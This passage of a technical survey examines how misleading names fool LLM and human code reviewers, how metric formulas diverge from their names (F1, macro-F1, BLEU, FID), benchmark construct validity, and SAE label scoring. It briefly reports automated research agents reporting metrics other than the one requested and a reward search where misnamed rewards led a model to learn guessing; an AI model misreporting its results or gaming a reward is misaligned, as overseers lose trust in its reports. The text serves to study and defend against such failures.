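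A separate experiment tested whether the direction of a reward matters when the agent receives it more reliably. The reward came from the old rule-based program, which still contained the blocking mistake. Agents trained only on game results won 57.2% of their games. Adding the program's reward lowered this to 46.7%, and adding the same reward with its sign reversed lowered it to 2.8%. The direction of the reward therefore mattered, but even the intended direction gave no advantage over leaving the extra reward out. Because the experiment had three training runs per condition and a known error in the rule, it can't show whether a fully correct reward would have helped.

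## Whether reviewers follow the name or the code

A reviewer who checks whether a function matches its name has normally read the name before the code. If the name shapes what the reviewer thinks the code does, the function will pass the check even if the name is wrong. This can happen to people and to language models, and researchers can measure it by changing the names in a program and leaving the rest of the code the same.

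### The renaming experiment

The experiment is a controlled version of McDermott's renaming test. A researcher replaces the names in a program, asks a reader who has not seen the original what the program does, and compares the response with the answers from readers of the original.

The new names determine what the comparison measures. Neutral names such as `func0` and `var1` show how much less readers understand when names carry no information. Shuffling a function's own names among its variables, or replacing them with misleading names from another program, shows what readers do when the names conflict with the code. For example, if a researcher renames `politeness`, the function that counts "please", to `message_length`, a reader who says it measures length has followed the name.

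Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, ran this experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and some smaller models. They took the misleading names from unrelated programs. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini was right.

| Task | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
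| Judge whether a description fits the code | 88.3% | 79.7% | 67.9% |
| Choose between the right description and that of the program the misleading names came from | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |
| Finish a half-written function so that it passes its tests | 88.2% | 83.9% | 73.2% |

The second task gives the clearest evidence. GPT-4o-mini did as well with neutral names as with the original ones, so the code alone was enough to answer. With misleading names, it still chose the wrong description about a quarter of the time. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did much the same, and GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell to 52%, close to guessing.

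In one completion example, the half-written function computed a mean absolute deviation, the average distance of some numbers from their mean. After the researchers renamed the function `even_odd_count`, GPT-3.5-turbo finished it with code that counted odd and even numbers. In a shuffled version, the variable holding the mean was named `mean_absolute_deviation`, and the model returned that variable as the answer.

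The function's name had the largest effect. Shen and colleagues replaced one name at a time and scored the models' one-sentence summaries by their word overlap with a reference description. The average score was 16.8 after they replaced the function's name, 18.5 for a parameter and 19.0 for a local variable. Function names appeared 1.1 times per sample on average, less often than the others, so frequency doesn't explain the difference. A likelier reason is that a function's name is already a short summary of the whole function, while a parameter's name describes one input. The experiment did not separate this from other differences, such as the name's position in the code. In reward code, the function's name is often the label the reviewer is supposed to check.

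The effect nearly disappeared when the question was narrow. In a separate test, models had to identify the type of a single variable, such as a list or a number, when the surrounding code determined the answer. Renaming that variable changed accuracy by at most about three percentage points, in no consistent direction. The test was easy because most of the types were simple, but the result still suggests that asking a reviewer which field a line reads is safer than asking what a function does.

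Shen and colleagues told the models that names might have been altered, showed them examples, and had them substitute neutral names before answering. Some scores improved, but none of these measures closed the gap. The models had still read the misleading names first, so this result doesn't show that renaming the code before a model receives it would fail. A model's confidence may also be a poor guide to whether a name has misled it, since *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) links misleading names to high-confidence errors.

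The four larger models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be less easily misled. The misleading names were also far from the truth, so the experiment doesn't show whether a nearly correct name like `thinking_steps_count` misleads readers more or less.

### Predicting a program's output

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tested somewhat newer models. They first asked the models to summarize Python classes with and without informative names, and had GPT-4o grade the summaries out of 100. Without informative names, GPT-4o's own score fell from 87.3 to 58.7, and DeepSeek V3's fell from 87.7 to 76.7. On programs from coding competitions, which mostly use very short variable names anyway, no model's score changed by more than six points.

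One of the classes implemented the game Minesweeper. GPT-4o recognised the game when the code had its original names, but without them it described line by line how the code updated a grid. That description is a poor summary of the program's purpose, but it may be more useful to a reviewer checking a name, who needs to know, for example, that `thinking_steps_count` counts lines.

Le and colleagues then gave models a program and an input and asked for the output. Names make no difference to the correct answer, yet accuracy still fell. These are the percentages of correct first answers on 96 of the more complex competition programs:

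| Names | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Coder | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.9 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 80.2 |
| Neutral | 75.5 | 94.5 | 98.6 | 65.3 |
| Look-alike strings of characters | 68.7 | 88.4 | 91.8 | 56.4 |
| Terms from an unrelated field | 72.1 | 89.7 | 98.6 | 63.9 |
| Misleading | 82.3 | 93.8 | 97.2 | 75.5 |

Misleading names lowered every model's accuracy less than look-alike strings did, so something other than the names' false meanings must account for much of the loss. Le and colleagues suspected that familiar names help models recall programs and outputs from their training data. To test this, they changed the inputs so that the old outputs were wrong. GPT-4o still gave the old output for 13 competition programs with their original names, but for only five with look-alike names and two with misleading ones. DeepSeek V3 never gave the old output, although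 its accuracy had also dropped with look-alike names. Look-alike names may also lower accuracy because they are hard to tell apart. A reviewer can avoid the problem by running the program instead of asking a model to predict its output.

### Names that mislead programmers

Human programmers rely on names too. Shen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which descriptive names helped programmers find defects faster and misleading cues led them to misinterpret the code at first.

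Some mismatches are regular enough for software to detect. In *Debugging Method Names*, Høst and Østvold (2009) used a large body of Java code to derive rules for what a method (a function that belongs to a class) usually does, given its name. They then searched well-known applications for methods that broke the rules. For example, a method called `containsField` should return true or false, not the field itself. In *Linguistic antipatterns*, Arnaoudova, Di Penta and Antoniol (2015) catalogued 17 recurring conflicts between names, comments and code, such as a "get" method that returns nothing. They found that 69% of developers who were new to the code considered these poor practice, compared with 51% of those who had written or maintained it. *IDEAL* (2021) is an open-source tool that looks for such conflicts and explains how to fix them.

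Rules like these would not catch the misnamed rewards in the mathematics search, because a function with "count" in its name follows the convention if it returns a whole number, whatever it counts.

A name that was accurate at first can also become wrong when the code changes. Kim, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How are We Detecting Inconsistent Method Names?*, collected 400 renamings that reviewers had prompted in open-source Java projects. One method was named `register` but only created and returned a token. The reviewer remarked that the name had made more sense when the method still stored something.

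### How often names and comments are wrong

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Based Identification of Inconsistent Method Names*, searched the histories of 430 Java projects for methods that developers had renamed without changing the code inside. After removing spelling corrections, synonyms and similar cases, they had 2,443 names that didn't fit the code and 1,296,743 that they treated as fitting, a ratio of 1 to 531.

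This ratio greatly understates the problem, because it counts only the bad names that somebody noticed and replaced. When the researchers read a random sample of 383 names presumed to fit, they judged that 17 (4.4%) didn't. At that rate, the whole group would contain about 57,000 bad names, more than twenty times the number found in the histories.

The same study tested five automatic detectors published between 2016 and 2022. On test sets with equal numbers of good and bad names, 53% to 56% of the names they flagged were bad. At a ratio of 1 bad name to 531 good ones, this fell to between 0.3% and 0.5% because bad names were much rarer. The unnoticed bad names make the detectors look somewhat worse than they are. One detector flagged 92% of bad names and 71% of good ones, so if about 4.6% of all names are bad, roughly 6% of its alarms would be correct, which is still too few to be useful.

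Comments are more detailed than names, so they can be wrong in more ways. In *DocPrism*, Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2025) examined 1,991 documented functions from 20 popular projects in four programming languages. Their tool flagged 337, and they confirmed a conflict in 211. So at least 211 functions, or about 11%, had a comment that contradicted the code or described something the code didn't do. One comment gave the return value as the highest index plus one, but the code returned the highest index.

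The tool was right in 63% of its reports, and the other 126 were false alarms. Simply asking a language model for inconsistencies works much worse. GPT-4.1 flagged 82% to 91% of the functions, often because the comment left out some detail of the code. Xu and colleagues reduced such flags by having the model list omissions separately from contradictions, then deleting the omissions automatically. An older detector was right in 83% of its reports on artificial mismatches, made by pairing comments with code from a different version. On real Java code, it flagged every function, and only 8% of the reports that Xu and colleagues checked were right.

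### Reviewing with the names removed

The simplest precaution is to give the reviewer a copy of the code with neutral names. Replacing the names is easy, and running both copies on the same inputs confirms that the behaviour hasn't changed. But the reviewer loses the help that accurate names give. When Shen and colleagues asked their four larger models whether a description fitted the code, accuracy with neutral names was 5 to 11 percentage points lower than with the original names and 10 to 17 points higher than with misleading ones. By these figures, removing names improves average accuracy only if at least a quarter to a half of them are misleading, far more than the rates measured in real projects.

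But someone checking names needs to find the misleading ones, so average accuracy is the wrong goal. One solution, which doubles the reading, is to have one reader describe the original and another describe the renamed copy, then look closely wherever the two descriptions differ.

Renaming tools also leave some clues behind. Names defined outside the function have to stay, or the code stops working. Comments have to be removed separately, as do strings such as `rotation_reward` in Eureka's dictionary of reward terms. Renaming doesn't help with MiniGrid's action numbers either, since the reviewer still has to look them up.

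### Asking for a description first

A lighter version hides only the function's name and comments until the reviewer has written down what the function returns. The variable names stay visible, which makes the code easier to follow. The function's name is hidden because it had the largest effect on summaries. The renaming experiments support this method only indirectly, because readers in them never saw the original name after answering.

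Writing the description and comparing it with the name takes time, and the comparison is difficult to automate. Four of the five detectors in the Java study generated a name from the code and measured how many words it shared with the real one. This measure treats `newDocumentBuilder` and `createDocumentBuilder` as different although they mean the same thing, so a person or a capable model has to judge the meaning. The method also misses errors if the description is vague. For example, "it scores the reasoning" would fit `step_by_step_accuracy` well enough to hide the fact that the code counts pieces of text that look like arithmetic and checks the final answer.

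### Generating tests from the name

A reviewer can also ask someone who has seen only the function's name to write down what it should do, then run the function to check. For example, someone who knew only the name `step_by_step_accuracy` could write the test in which false sums earned full marks.

*CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) automated this for documentation, which is more detailed than a name. A language model writes tests from the documentation, and the tool runs them on the code. If a test fails, the model writes a new version of the function from the same documentation. The tool reports a problem only if the new version passes a test that the original failed and fails none that the original passed.

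In one example, the documentation for a text-matching function wrongly described it as ignoring case. The comparison happened several layers down in other functions, and GPT-4.1-mini usually missed the error when asked about it directly. A test that compares "HELLO World!" with "hell" exposes the error.

The researchers tried the method on 71 Java functions with known errors in their documentation, and on the corrected versions. The tests alone caught 59% of the errors but wrongly flagged 37% of the corrected versions. Adding the second step cut false alarms to 3%, but the tool then caught only 21% of the errors. When one function in ten had an error, 39% of the tool's reports were right. Results were similar on nine live projects, where 30 of the tool's 74 reports were right. Thirteen of those were serious enough to send to the maintainers, who have since fixed ten.

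Most of the missed errors came from tests that wouldn't compile or didn't cover the case that mattered. The false alarms mostly came from gaps in the documentation, which the model filled with the same wrong guess in both the tests and the new code. A name alone leaves far more to guess. Sometimes the guess is still useful, as with `set_value`, a function in a Rust finance library. Its documentation didn't explain what it returned, and the generated tests expected the new value, as is usual for such functions. The function returned the difference between the new value and the old one.

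## Checking a metric's formula against its name

A reward function may serve a single training run, but the same metric can appear in hundreds of papers. Anyone who wants to know what it measures can run three checks, in this order:

1. Write out the formula, substitute the paper's own definition of each term, and simplify.
2. Recompute the scores from the system's raw outputs with an independent implementation.
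3. Make up some cases whose right ranking is obvious, and see whether the metric ranks them that way.

### An F1 score that reduces to accuracy

In their search for rewards for grade-school mathematics, Ahmadi and colleagues ranked the 50 candidates by F1. They chose it because it "balances answer correctness against format compliance". Format matters because the model sometimes failed to put its final number in the marked block. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out as

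$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} .$$

These letters usually stand for true positives, false positives and false negatives. In the paper, $TP$ is the number of questions with a right answer, $FP$ the number with a wrong answer, and $FN$ the number with no readable answer. Every question falls into exactly one of these groups, so the three counts add up to $N$, the total number of questions. Replacing $FP + FN$ with $N - TP$ gives

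$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{TP + N} = \frac{2a}{1+a},$$

where $a = TP/N$ is the accuracy, the share of all questions with a right answer. The paper does not mention this simplification, but it follows from the definitions, and the published scores agree with it.

| Rewards used in training | Accuracy $a$ | $2a/(1+a)$ | Reported F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fixed rewards plus one generated reward from each round | 0.660 | 0.795 | 0.795 |
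| Three fixed rewards only | 0.438 | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| Three fixed rewards plus five generated ones picked at random | 0.024 | 0.047 | 0.047 |

The paper's other pairs of accuracy and F1 also fit, to within rounding. Since $2a/(1+a)$ rises with $a$, F1 ranks the trained models in the same order as accuracy. It adds no information about format, because an unreadable answer lowers it by the same amount as a wrong one.

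The paper's accuracy and recall figures for two of the trained models are enough to work out roughly how those models' answers divided.

| Rewards used in training | Right | Wrong | Unreadable | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rewards plus the top three | 772 | 302 | 245 | 0.738 |
| Fixed rewards plus five, with shorter training | 780 | 449 | 90 | 0.743 |

The first model gave nearly three times as many unreadable answers as the second, yet their F1 scores are almost equal. The model trained on `efficiency_vs_accuracy`, which had learned to guess, is a more extreme case. It put a readable number in the right place 99.3% of the time but had an F1 of 0.059.

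Ranking by F1 did no harm, since the search would have picked the same winners by accuracy. But the description of F1 doesn't match what it computes, which could lead a reader to take a high F1 as evidence of good formatting, or to think that 0.795 means the model got about four in five questions right, when it got two in three. F1 doesn't exaggerate the search's improvement, though. From the fixed rewards alone to the best combination, the bottom and top of the paper's main comparison, F1 rises by 0.19 and accuracy by 0.22.

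Ahmadi and colleagues did measure format separately, in a supplement. They rescored the answers, accepting a number from anywhere in the response if the marked block was unreadable. Accuracy rose by only one or two percentage points for the models trained with large combinations of rewards, but by nine for the model trained with the top three. About half of that model's unreadable answers therefore contained the right number. Without the format requirement, it did as well as the models trained with more rewards.

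The ranking would reverse if recall meant the share of all questions the model answered correctly and precision kept its meaning. A wrong answer would then count against the model twice and an unreadable one only once. The first model in the table above would score 0.645 and the second 0.612, so the model with more unreadable answers would rank higher. Both versions are harmonic means of quantities that researchers could reasonably call precision and recall, so readers can't tell from the name F1 alone which version a paper used.

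### Two formulas for macro-F1

The same problem affects a standard metric for systems that sort items into several classes. Macro-F1 is supposed to give rare classes as much weight as common ones. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, pointed out that researchers were using two formulas under that name. With $P_i$ and $R_i$ as the precision and recall for class $i$, and $n$ classes, some papers calculate an F1 for each class and then average:

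$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{2P_iR_i}{P_i+R_i} .$$

Others average precision and recall over the classes and then calculate one F1 from the averages:

$$\frac{2\bar{P}\bar{R}}{\bar{P}+\bar{R}} .$$

In one example, class A has 100 items and class B has 10,100. The classifier assigns all 100 As to A, but also 10,000 of the Bs, so it gets only 200 of the 10,200 items right. Class A has a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.01, and class B has the reverse. Each class has an F1 of about 0.02, and so does their average. But if we average precision and recall across the classes first and then compute F1, all three are about 0.505, because the high recall for one class offsets the low recall for the other.

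Opitz and Burst proved that the F1 of averages is always at least as high as the average of F1s, and that the gap can reach 0.5. The gap is usually much smaller, and it stayed below 0.02 in their simulations with classes of equal size. The two formulas can also rank classifiers differently: in one example, a bias towards one class raised the F1 of averages from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowered the average of F1s from 0.49 to 0.48. They recommended the average of F1s, and asked researchers at least to say which formula they had used.

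Both formulas remained in use. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) calls the F1 of averages a "doppelganger" and lists papers that used it as late as 2022. A reader who has the confusion matrix can calculate both versions and see which matches the published score.

### One formula applied to different inputs

Sometimes everyone agrees on the formula but feeds it different inputs. Writing out the formula won't reveal this, so the second check is needed.

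BLEU, long the main metric for machine translation, measures how much of a translation's wording also appears in a reference translation by a person. In its usual form it is

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \times \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\Big),$$

where $p_n$ is the share of the translation's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and $BP$ is a penalty for translations shorter than the reference. Papers usually multiply the result by 100. The formula doesn't define a word, so software has to decide whether "rich-text" is one word or several and whether a capital letter makes a difference.

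*A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) scored the output of a single translation system several times, splitting the text into words in a different common way each time. From German to English, the BLEU score ranged from 31.2 to 33.0, a larger difference than the improvements many papers reported. Over 12 language pairs, the range averaged about one point. The number of reference translations mattered even more. From English to Finnish, the same output scored 22.04 against one reference and 25.25 against two.

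Post then tried to find out how seven influential papers had calculated their scores. He couldn't be certain about four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. His own software had also altered the reference text by mistake at one stage, which shifted his scores by half a point.

His remedy was SacreBLEU, a program that downloads the reference translations, splits the text into words itself, and prints a line recording every setting. It caught on, and *TensorBLEU* (2025) describes it as the gold standard for published scores. But it helps only if researchers use it and report its settings. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, found that in 2020 researchers were still copying BLEU scores from earlier papers into their comparisons. They did not always use SacreBLEU, and they often left out the line of settings.

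The variation can be larger in other fields that adopted the metric. *Code to Comment "Translation"* (2020) compared several versions of BLEU that researchers had used to grade machine-written code comments. For one comment, splitting the text differently changed the score by more than 15 points in one version and by nearly 40 in another.

ROUGE, a similar metric for summaries, has had the same problem. *CiteBench* (2022) rebuilt earlier systems and found that switching from one ROUGE package to another raised scores by about three points. One package reduced words to their stems by default, so that "running" matched "runs", and the other did not. In 2023, Max Grusky added a mock system to a table of news summarizers. It scored 74 on one form of ROUGE because of how he had set up the scoring. The best real system in the table scored about 48, and copying the first three sentences of each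 article scores about 40. He also found that errors in some common packages made their scores wrong.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is a common metric for generated images. It passes real and generated images through an image-recognition network and measures how far apart the two sets of activations are, so a lower score is better. The network takes small images, so the software has to shrink larger ones first. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) found that some widely used shrinking functions distort fine detail enough to change the score. In one test, such a function raised the score to about 7, but on several well-known collections of human and animal faces it lowered the score, making an image generator look better than it is.

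In all of these cases, someone with the raw outputs can find the discrepancy by rescoring them with different software. Copied scores don't help, because they already include the choices in question. Agreement between two programs is weaker evidence if one program's code or default settings were copied from the other.

### When a correct calculation measures the wrong thing

Recomputing BLEU can show that the number is right, but not that it measures the quality of a translation. That takes the third check. Suppose the reference translation is "The patient should not take this medicine with food or milk", and two systems produce these translations:

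| Translation | BLEU |
|---|---|
| The patient should take this medicine with food or milk | 71 |
| Avoid combining this drug with meals or dairy | 0 |

The first translation leaves out "not", which makes its advice dangerous, but it scores 71 because all of its words occur in the reference, mostly in the same order. The second gives the right advice but scores 0 by the formula above because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference. Any sensible measure of translation quality would rank the second higher.

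Researchers designed BLEU for whole collections of text, where such cases partly average out, so a single pair of sentences doesn't discredit it. Post writes that BLEU correlates reasonably well with human judgment and has guided a decade and a half of progress in translation. Researchers who generate other kinds of text have been less satisfied. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) cites several studies in which BLEU and ROUGE correlated poorly with people's ratings, and notes that automatic metrics do not detect factual errors such as wrong names and numbers. A constructed case like the one above shows users which errors the metric can miss, but not how often those errors occur in their own data.

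Psychologists say a test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the thing it is supposed to measure, such as intelligence or anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two traditional requirements to language models. Tests of the same ability should agree with one another (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Benchmarks with "math" in their names should therefore rank models similarly. If they agree just as closely with a test of historical knowledge, they may be measuring general ability or the size of the model. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both requirements to examine 56 benchmarks.

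Such tests are still far from routine. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. They recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, what tasks it used, how it scored them, and what its creators claimed.

| Feature of the benchmark or its paper | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
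| Gives evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compares itself with benchmarks for similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Scores at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Requires structured output formats for at least some answers | 21.1% |

Nearly half of the definitions were of concepts that researchers understand differently, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks.

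These counts describe what benchmark papers report, not how many benchmarks are misnamed. Whether a benchmark's creators argued for its validity doesn't establish whether it is valid. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement was only moderate (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also left out benchmarks that companies had published outside the conferences.

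Bean and colleagues applied their recommendations to GSM8K, the set of word problems that Ahmadi and colleagues used. They judged it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, although some models have probably seen its questions in training. They were less satisfied with its creators' description of it as a test of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and a model could fail for reasons that have little to do with logic. "Grade-school mathematics performance" is therefore a more accurate name for what the scores measure than "logical reasoning".

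### Metrics written by a language model

Although a language model wrote the rewards in Eureka and the mathematics search, people had to supply the measure of success. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) introduces LEARN-Opt, a system that removes this requirement. LEARN-Opt starts from a written description of the machine and its task. It generates reward functions and trains an agent on each one, as Eureka does, but language models also write the task's metrics and the rule for ranking the reward functions.

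Cardenoso and Caarls report that LEARN-Opt performed as well as Eureka or better, with less information about the task. They also found that the average candidate fails, so the system has to run several times to find a good one. If most candidates are bad, the outcome depends on whether the metric can pick out the few good ones. A faulty metric will favor whichever candidate benefits from its fault.

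The reward and the metric also come from the same description, so a language model that misreads it could make the same mistake in both, and their agreement would then look like confirmation. A person can guard against this with the third check, by recording a good attempt at the task, a mediocre one and a failure, and running the generated metric on all three. This takes much less work than designing a metric by hand, but it still requires someone who can recognize a good attempt.

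### Automated research systems

AI systems that carry out whole research projects choose metrics, write the code that computes them, and describe the results in a paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested whether two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, would pick whichever metric made their results look better.

The researchers invented a task in which a program has to accept or reject strings of colored shapes according to a hidden rule. The instructions included two equally reasonable versions of accuracy. One gave more weight to strings with many different shapes, and the other to strings with many different colors. The researchers then corrupted some of the correct answers in the test data so that one version would come out lower than the other, and varied which version the instructions listed first. Each system did 40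 runs.

When the shape version came first in the list, Agent Laboratory reported only that version in all 20 runs, including the ten in which that version gave the lower score. When the color version came first, it reported both versions in 17 of 20 runs. Its choice therefore depended on the order of the list, not on the results. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither version in 16 of its 40 runs and substituted something else, such as F1 or the training loss. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system chose metrics to flatter its results, but a reader who assumed that the reported metric was the requested one would often be wrong.

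They also tested whether another language model could detect misused metrics in 200 projects. Half of the projects had the problem, and the researchers had introduced it by hand in many of those. Given only the finished paper, the model was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. When it also had the project's code and logs, it was right 73.5% of the time, catching 76% of the misused metrics but wrongly flagging 29% of the sound projects. At those rates, if only one project in ten had a misused metric, about 23% of the projects it flagged would have one.

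Papers written by people can also differ from their code. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 such discrepancies from 72 papers, using reports by people who had tried to reproduce the work or had raised an issue with the code. In just over half, the code did something different from what the paper described. The rest were steps missing from the paper or the code. Some discrepancies involved metrics, but more involved the algorithm or the training objective. Because the collection contains only problems that somebody noticed, it can't show how common such discrepancies are.

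Baumgärtner and Gurevych then gave 22 language models each paper and its code and asked them to list discrepancies between the two. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the known ones. Newer models may find more. In a closer look at 20 papers, the discrepancies that stronger models reported were usually real (88% for GPT-5 and 95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro). A reported discrepancy is therefore much stronger evidence than an empty list.

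The models had the most difficulty with steps that were in the code but not in the paper. An undisclosed way of splitting text into words before calculating BLEU is an example. A model comparing a paper with its code has no sentence to check such a step against, so it has to judge whether the step is a routine detail or changes the result.

Checking a metric's formula against its name requires access to the code. *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) examined 49 bioinformatics projects and found that the links to the code no longer worked for five of them.

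## Scoring a sparse-autoencoder label on recorded text

Researchers test an SAE feature's label by using it to predict where the feature fires. They can't check the label by writing out a formula, which was enough to show that one F1 score was accuracy in another form. To run the test, they record where the feature fires as the model processes a large body of text. Then they give a judge, usually another language model, the label and some of the texts but not the activations. If the label describes the feature, the judge should be able to work out where it fired.

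### Three prediction tasks

The three standard scores are simulation, detection and fuzzing, and the judge does a different task for each. The feature in EleutherAI's example, which fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", could be labeled "the word 'stop'" to illustrate them.

In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced for neurons, the judge predicts how strongly the feature fires on every token. With this label, it would put a high number on each "stop" and zero on everything else. The score is the correlation between the predictions $s_t$ and the recorded activations $a_t$ over all tokens $t$:

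$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t-\bar{s})(a_t-\bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})^2}} .$$

Perfect predictions score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. The score depends only on the pattern of the predictions, so doubling every prediction would leave it unchanged.

The score depends heavily on which texts the test includes. In the hypothetical text used earlier, "stop" occurs 1,000 times and the feature fires on 100 of them. If the test includes only short passages around those 100 firings, nearly every predicted firing is right and $r$ is close to 1. Over the whole text, 900 of the 1,000 predicted firings are wrong, and $r$ drops to about 0.32. Researchers have usually run simulation on activating passages, sometimes with random ones mixed in, so published scores tend to be closer to the first figure.

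In detection scoring, a judge predicts whether a text activates the feature, not how strongly. In the version by Paulo and colleagues, the judge reads the label and five short texts in random order, then answers 1 (activates) or 0 (does not) for each text. The score is the share of correct answers. With equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, guessing gives 0.5 on average.

Fuzzing also tests the label on individual tokens, but it marks tokens in each text instead of asking the judge to find them. In some texts the marked tokens are the ones on which the feature fired, and in others they are different tokens. The judge says whether the marked tokens fit the label, and the score is again the share of right answers.

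Simulation costs much more than the other two. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 labels on 100 texts each, at the prices of the time:

| Score | Input tokens per label | Cost with Llama 3.1 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, one token at a time | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |
| Simulation, whole text at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
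| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |

The cheaper kind of simulation needs the probabilities that the judge assigns to the tokens in its prompt, but providers of leading commercial models do not supply them.

### Where the scores disagree

Detection doesn't test where in the text the feature fires, so a label can pass while naming the right kind of text but the wrong word. Fuzzing can miss a label that names the right word but leaves out the context. Given the label "the word 'stop'", a judge will accept marks around "stop" and reject marks around "the" or "bus", so the label gets a perfect score even though it omits that "don't" matters.

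The label for one feature in Gemma 2 9B described linking verbs that introduce more information about a subject, usually in formal or descriptive writing. The feature fired mostly on phrases such as "this is technically correct syntax". The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the judge could recognize a marked "is". It scored 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because many texts contain a linking verb and the judge accepted several on which the feature never fired.

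Another feature's label, which described web addresses that contain query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The gap is large even allowing for the different scales, on which guessing scores 0.5 for fuzzing and 0 for simulation. Fuzzing was easy because the judge only had to tell a marked web address from a marked ordinary word. Simulation required the judge to predict which pieces of the address the feature fired on, and the label didn't help with that.

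Across 800 labels, Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation, and detection 0.44. They also had people rate how well 81 labels fitted particular texts. Fuzzing agreed best with these ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). A far cheaper score uses a small model to measure how similar in meaning the label is to each text. It costs about $50 per 100,000 labels but reached only 0.32. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score. Fuzzing and detection are a sensible pair because each compensates for the other's main weakness.

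### Random negatives favor broad labels

Detection has a further problem, which lies in the texts that do not activate the feature. Let $h$ be the share of activating texts that the judge accepts as fitting the label, and $q$ the share of non-activating texts that it accepts. With equal numbers of both,

$$\text{detection score} = \frac{h + (1-q)}{2} .$$

If the judge applies the label correctly, $h$ is the label's precision. Sensitivity also depends on how often the feature fires in ordinary text. Writing $r_f$ for that rate,

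$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{r_f\,h}{r_f\,h + (1-r_f)\,q} .$$

Because $r_f$ is tiny for most SAE features, even a tiny $q$ can greatly reduce the sensitivity while barely affecting the detection score. Suppose one text in 1,000 contains "stop" and one in 10,000 activates the feature. The label "the word 'stop'" then has a sensitivity of 0.1. But if a tester picks 100 non-activating texts at random, about nine times out of ten none of them will contain "stop" and the label will get a perfect detection score.

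A hard negative for this feature would be a near miss such as "the bus stop is closed", which contains "stop" without "don't" or "won't" before it. The table compares three labels for the feature, assuming a judge who applies each label correctly. As before, 60% of the firings follow "don't" and 40% follow "won't".

| Label | Detection score, random negatives | Detection score, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
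| the word "stop" | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With random negatives, the broad label scores the same as the correct one and higher than the narrow one. A researcher choosing a label by this score would have no reason to prefer the correct label to the broad one. With hard negatives, the broad label does no better than guessing.

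Finding hard negatives for a real feature is less simple, because the tester doesn't know the near misses in advance. EleutherAI proposed finding another feature with a similar decoder direction and taking texts that activate it but not the original feature. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, instead searched for sentences similar to the activating ones. They found that this exposed biases in existing methods, which tend to produce labels that are too broad and to overlook features with several unrelated triggers. They also built labels from separate components and revised them repeatedly using a tree-shaped search, and both changes improved the labels.

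A hard-negative score depends on how close the negatives are, so scores from two studies with different negatives aren't comparable. The score also overstates how often a user would find the label wrong, because near misses are rarer in ordinary text than in the test. The label "the word 'stop'" scores 0.5 on the hard test whether near misses make up one in a hundred ordinary texts or one in a million.

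Reporting both scores avoids some of this. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) scored each label on up to 50 activating texts, 50 random negatives and up to 50 hard negatives. These texts came from different articles than the ones used to write the labels, so a label couldn't succeed by repeating details of the texts it was based on. Two language models wrote labels and judged each other's, which guards against a label scoring well only because the model that wrote it understands its odd phrasing.

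### Strong and weak activations

The choice of activating texts also affects the score. If a tester uses only the feature's strongest activations, which are also the ones the label was written from, the score doesn't measure how well the label fits weaker ones. To avoid this, Paulo and colleagues took ten texts from each tenth of the activation range. They also used 100 texts on which the feature did not fire.

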